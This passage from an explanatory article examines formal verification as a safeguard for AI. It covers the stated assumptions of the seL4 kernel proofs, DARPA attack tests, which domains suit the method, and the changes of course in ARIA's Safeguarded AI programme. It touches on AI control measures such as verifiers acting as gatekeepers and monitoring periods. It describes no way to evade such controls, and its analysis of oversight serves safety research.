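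Short authorisation periods also narrow the claim, but the developers must complete a new verification for each one. The length of the period limits how small a shift monitoring can detect before the decision to renew. With one independent reading per minute, a day's data can reveal a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations at the error rates used above. With one reading per hour, the shift must be about 0.9 standard deviations to be detected.

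Developers can also aim to prove properties that depend on little outside the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or stops after a certain time. Such properties could limit the damage from an AI system that nobody can prove safe in a broader sense, though they do not establish that its advice is good or that its plans are harmless.

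### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 have proved that its code meets its specification, which is one of the best-known examples of a narrow claim. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory, and a microkernel such as seL4 keeps that part as small as possible. According to seL4's description of the proofs, they also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

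The developers publish a list of what could still go wrong. The table gives the main entries from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The hand-written low-level code is correct | A mistake in about 340 lines, in the version for ARM processors |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state | A mistake in about 1,200 lines |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A fault, tampering, or use outside its operating conditions |
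| Other devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | A device that overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Leaks through timing, which the model leaves out |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets do not leak, and the developers say it is false. The theorem is still correct, but it covers only the channels in the model, so it does not rule out an attacker learning a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

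The developers also acknowledge a weakness in their treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of one another's data. They proved that the kernel meets certain conditions for using it safely, but people had to draw up those conditions, and the proof checker cannot detect a missing one. This part of the proof's hardware model, which is an environment model like any other, therefore depends on human judgement.

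Most of these assumptions are small and specific enough to work on. The developers have reviewed the unproved low-level code by hand. They have also proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct, down to a precise specification. When they first reported the proof in *seL4*, they also had to assume the compiler was correct. On some processors they no longer do, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output. Other assumptions will always remain. The developers write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", and the kernel may misbehave if, for example, a cosmic ray changes a value in memory.

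A programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA tested the claim by having attackers try to break into real systems protected by formally verified components, including seL4. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence for proving software secure, but the proof did not require predicting the weather or the pilot's decisions. Nobody could write a comparably short list of assumptions for a claim that a self-driving car will never hurt anyone in a city.

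### Which domains suit the method?

Ammann and some other supporters recommend the method for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. The method suits problems that depend on human behaviour only if individual differences average out.

Independent differences between a million households largely cancel out in total electricity demand, as they did for the emissions of Dutch cars. But a heatwave or a televised football final makes many households change their use together, so the model has to include such shared causes. Averaging doesn't help if the outcome depends on one operator's decision.

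Ammann proposes using formal methods to make scientific models of climate, epidemics and the economy easier to audit and combine, without certifying a machine to act alone. This aim is more modest because the evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain. Verification might then check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

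The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann is now its director. It began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would persuade others to release powerful AI only behind a verifier.

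The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme redirected the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

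The programme then dropped its planned second phase of cyber-physical demonstrations, in which AI would have controlled or advised on physical operations, and turned first to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives two main reasons. AI had advanced faster than the programme projected, which disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and the need for reliable tools was most urgent in cybersecurity. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using verifiers as gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now puts more weight on making society resilient.

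None of these reasons was a failure of environment models. The first-phase projects continued, and Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. But the change postpones the harder test. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power or water system. A successful firewall would show that AI can help prove important software secure, but it would provide much less evidence about whether anyone can model everything that affects a power grid.

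Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis that as proof becomes easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small program can check the proofs, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want and whether the assumptions fit the world. Ammann therefore wants tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools would help most with assumptions that somebody has written down. They would help less with finding an influence that is missing from both the model and the data, a problem Ammann does not claim to have solved.

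The programme is now paying teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify security-critical software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A separate track funds attempts to break such systems. These attempts can expose false assumptions as well as mistakes in the code. It is too early to judge the cybersecurity work by its results, because the call listed 31 October 2026 as a cut-off date for proposals and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the funding for builders as open on a rolling basis.
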